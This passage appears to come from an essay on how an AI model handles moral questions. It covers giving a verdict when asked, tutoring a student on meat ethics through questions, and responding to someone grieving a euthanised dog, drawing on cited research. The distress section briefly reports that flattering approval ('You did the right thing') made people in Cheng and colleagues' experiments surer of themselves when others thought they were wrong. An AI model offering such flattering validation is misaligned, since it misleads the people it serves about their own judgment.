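A user who types "But what do you think?" has asked for a verdict, so the objection to volunteering one no longer applies. Answering with another question would be evasive. It is best for the assistant to set out the arguments first, then give its verdict and name the best opposing view, because AI summaries influenced attitudes somewhat more when they appeared at the top of a page. The verdict must also be the same whether the user has mentioned being a farmer or a vegan. A company that worries about giving millions of people the same opinion can reasonably have its assistant decline to give one, as long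 as the assistant says plainly that it is declining and still sets out the arguments.

**Homework.** A student writing an essay on the ethics of meat is supposed to learn how to argue. *Deciding by Default*, the published version of Sunstein's comparison, favours active choosing where people want to choose and where learning is feasible and important. That makes questions a good choice here, even though they take longer. They work better after a brief survey of the main arguments, because a student who has never met those arguments will struggle to answer "What are you assuming?" Even then, the student may not learn much from the questions. When BIT removed Pip and gave people new problems of two kinds they had already met, those who had used the questioning version showed no less bias than anyone else. If the assignment is to defend one side in a debate, the assistant should help build that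 case and point out the objections the student will have to answer.

**Distress.** Suppose someone writes that they feel like a murderer because they had their old dog put down. The assistant should respond to the grief first, ask whether they are safe if anything suggests they might not be, and encourage them to talk to someone they trust. It should leave the moral question until the person wants to return to it, because they haven't asked for a survey of views on euthanasia, and questioning their assumptions would be cruel. It can truthfully say that many caring owners face the same decision and doubt themselves afterwards. It should be more careful about saying "You did the right thing" when it knows only one side of the story, since that kind of approval made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments surer of themselves when others thought they were wrong. Those experiments used fairly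 minor conflicts to avoid upsetting participants, so how a moral answer affects someone in real anguish remains largely unknown.
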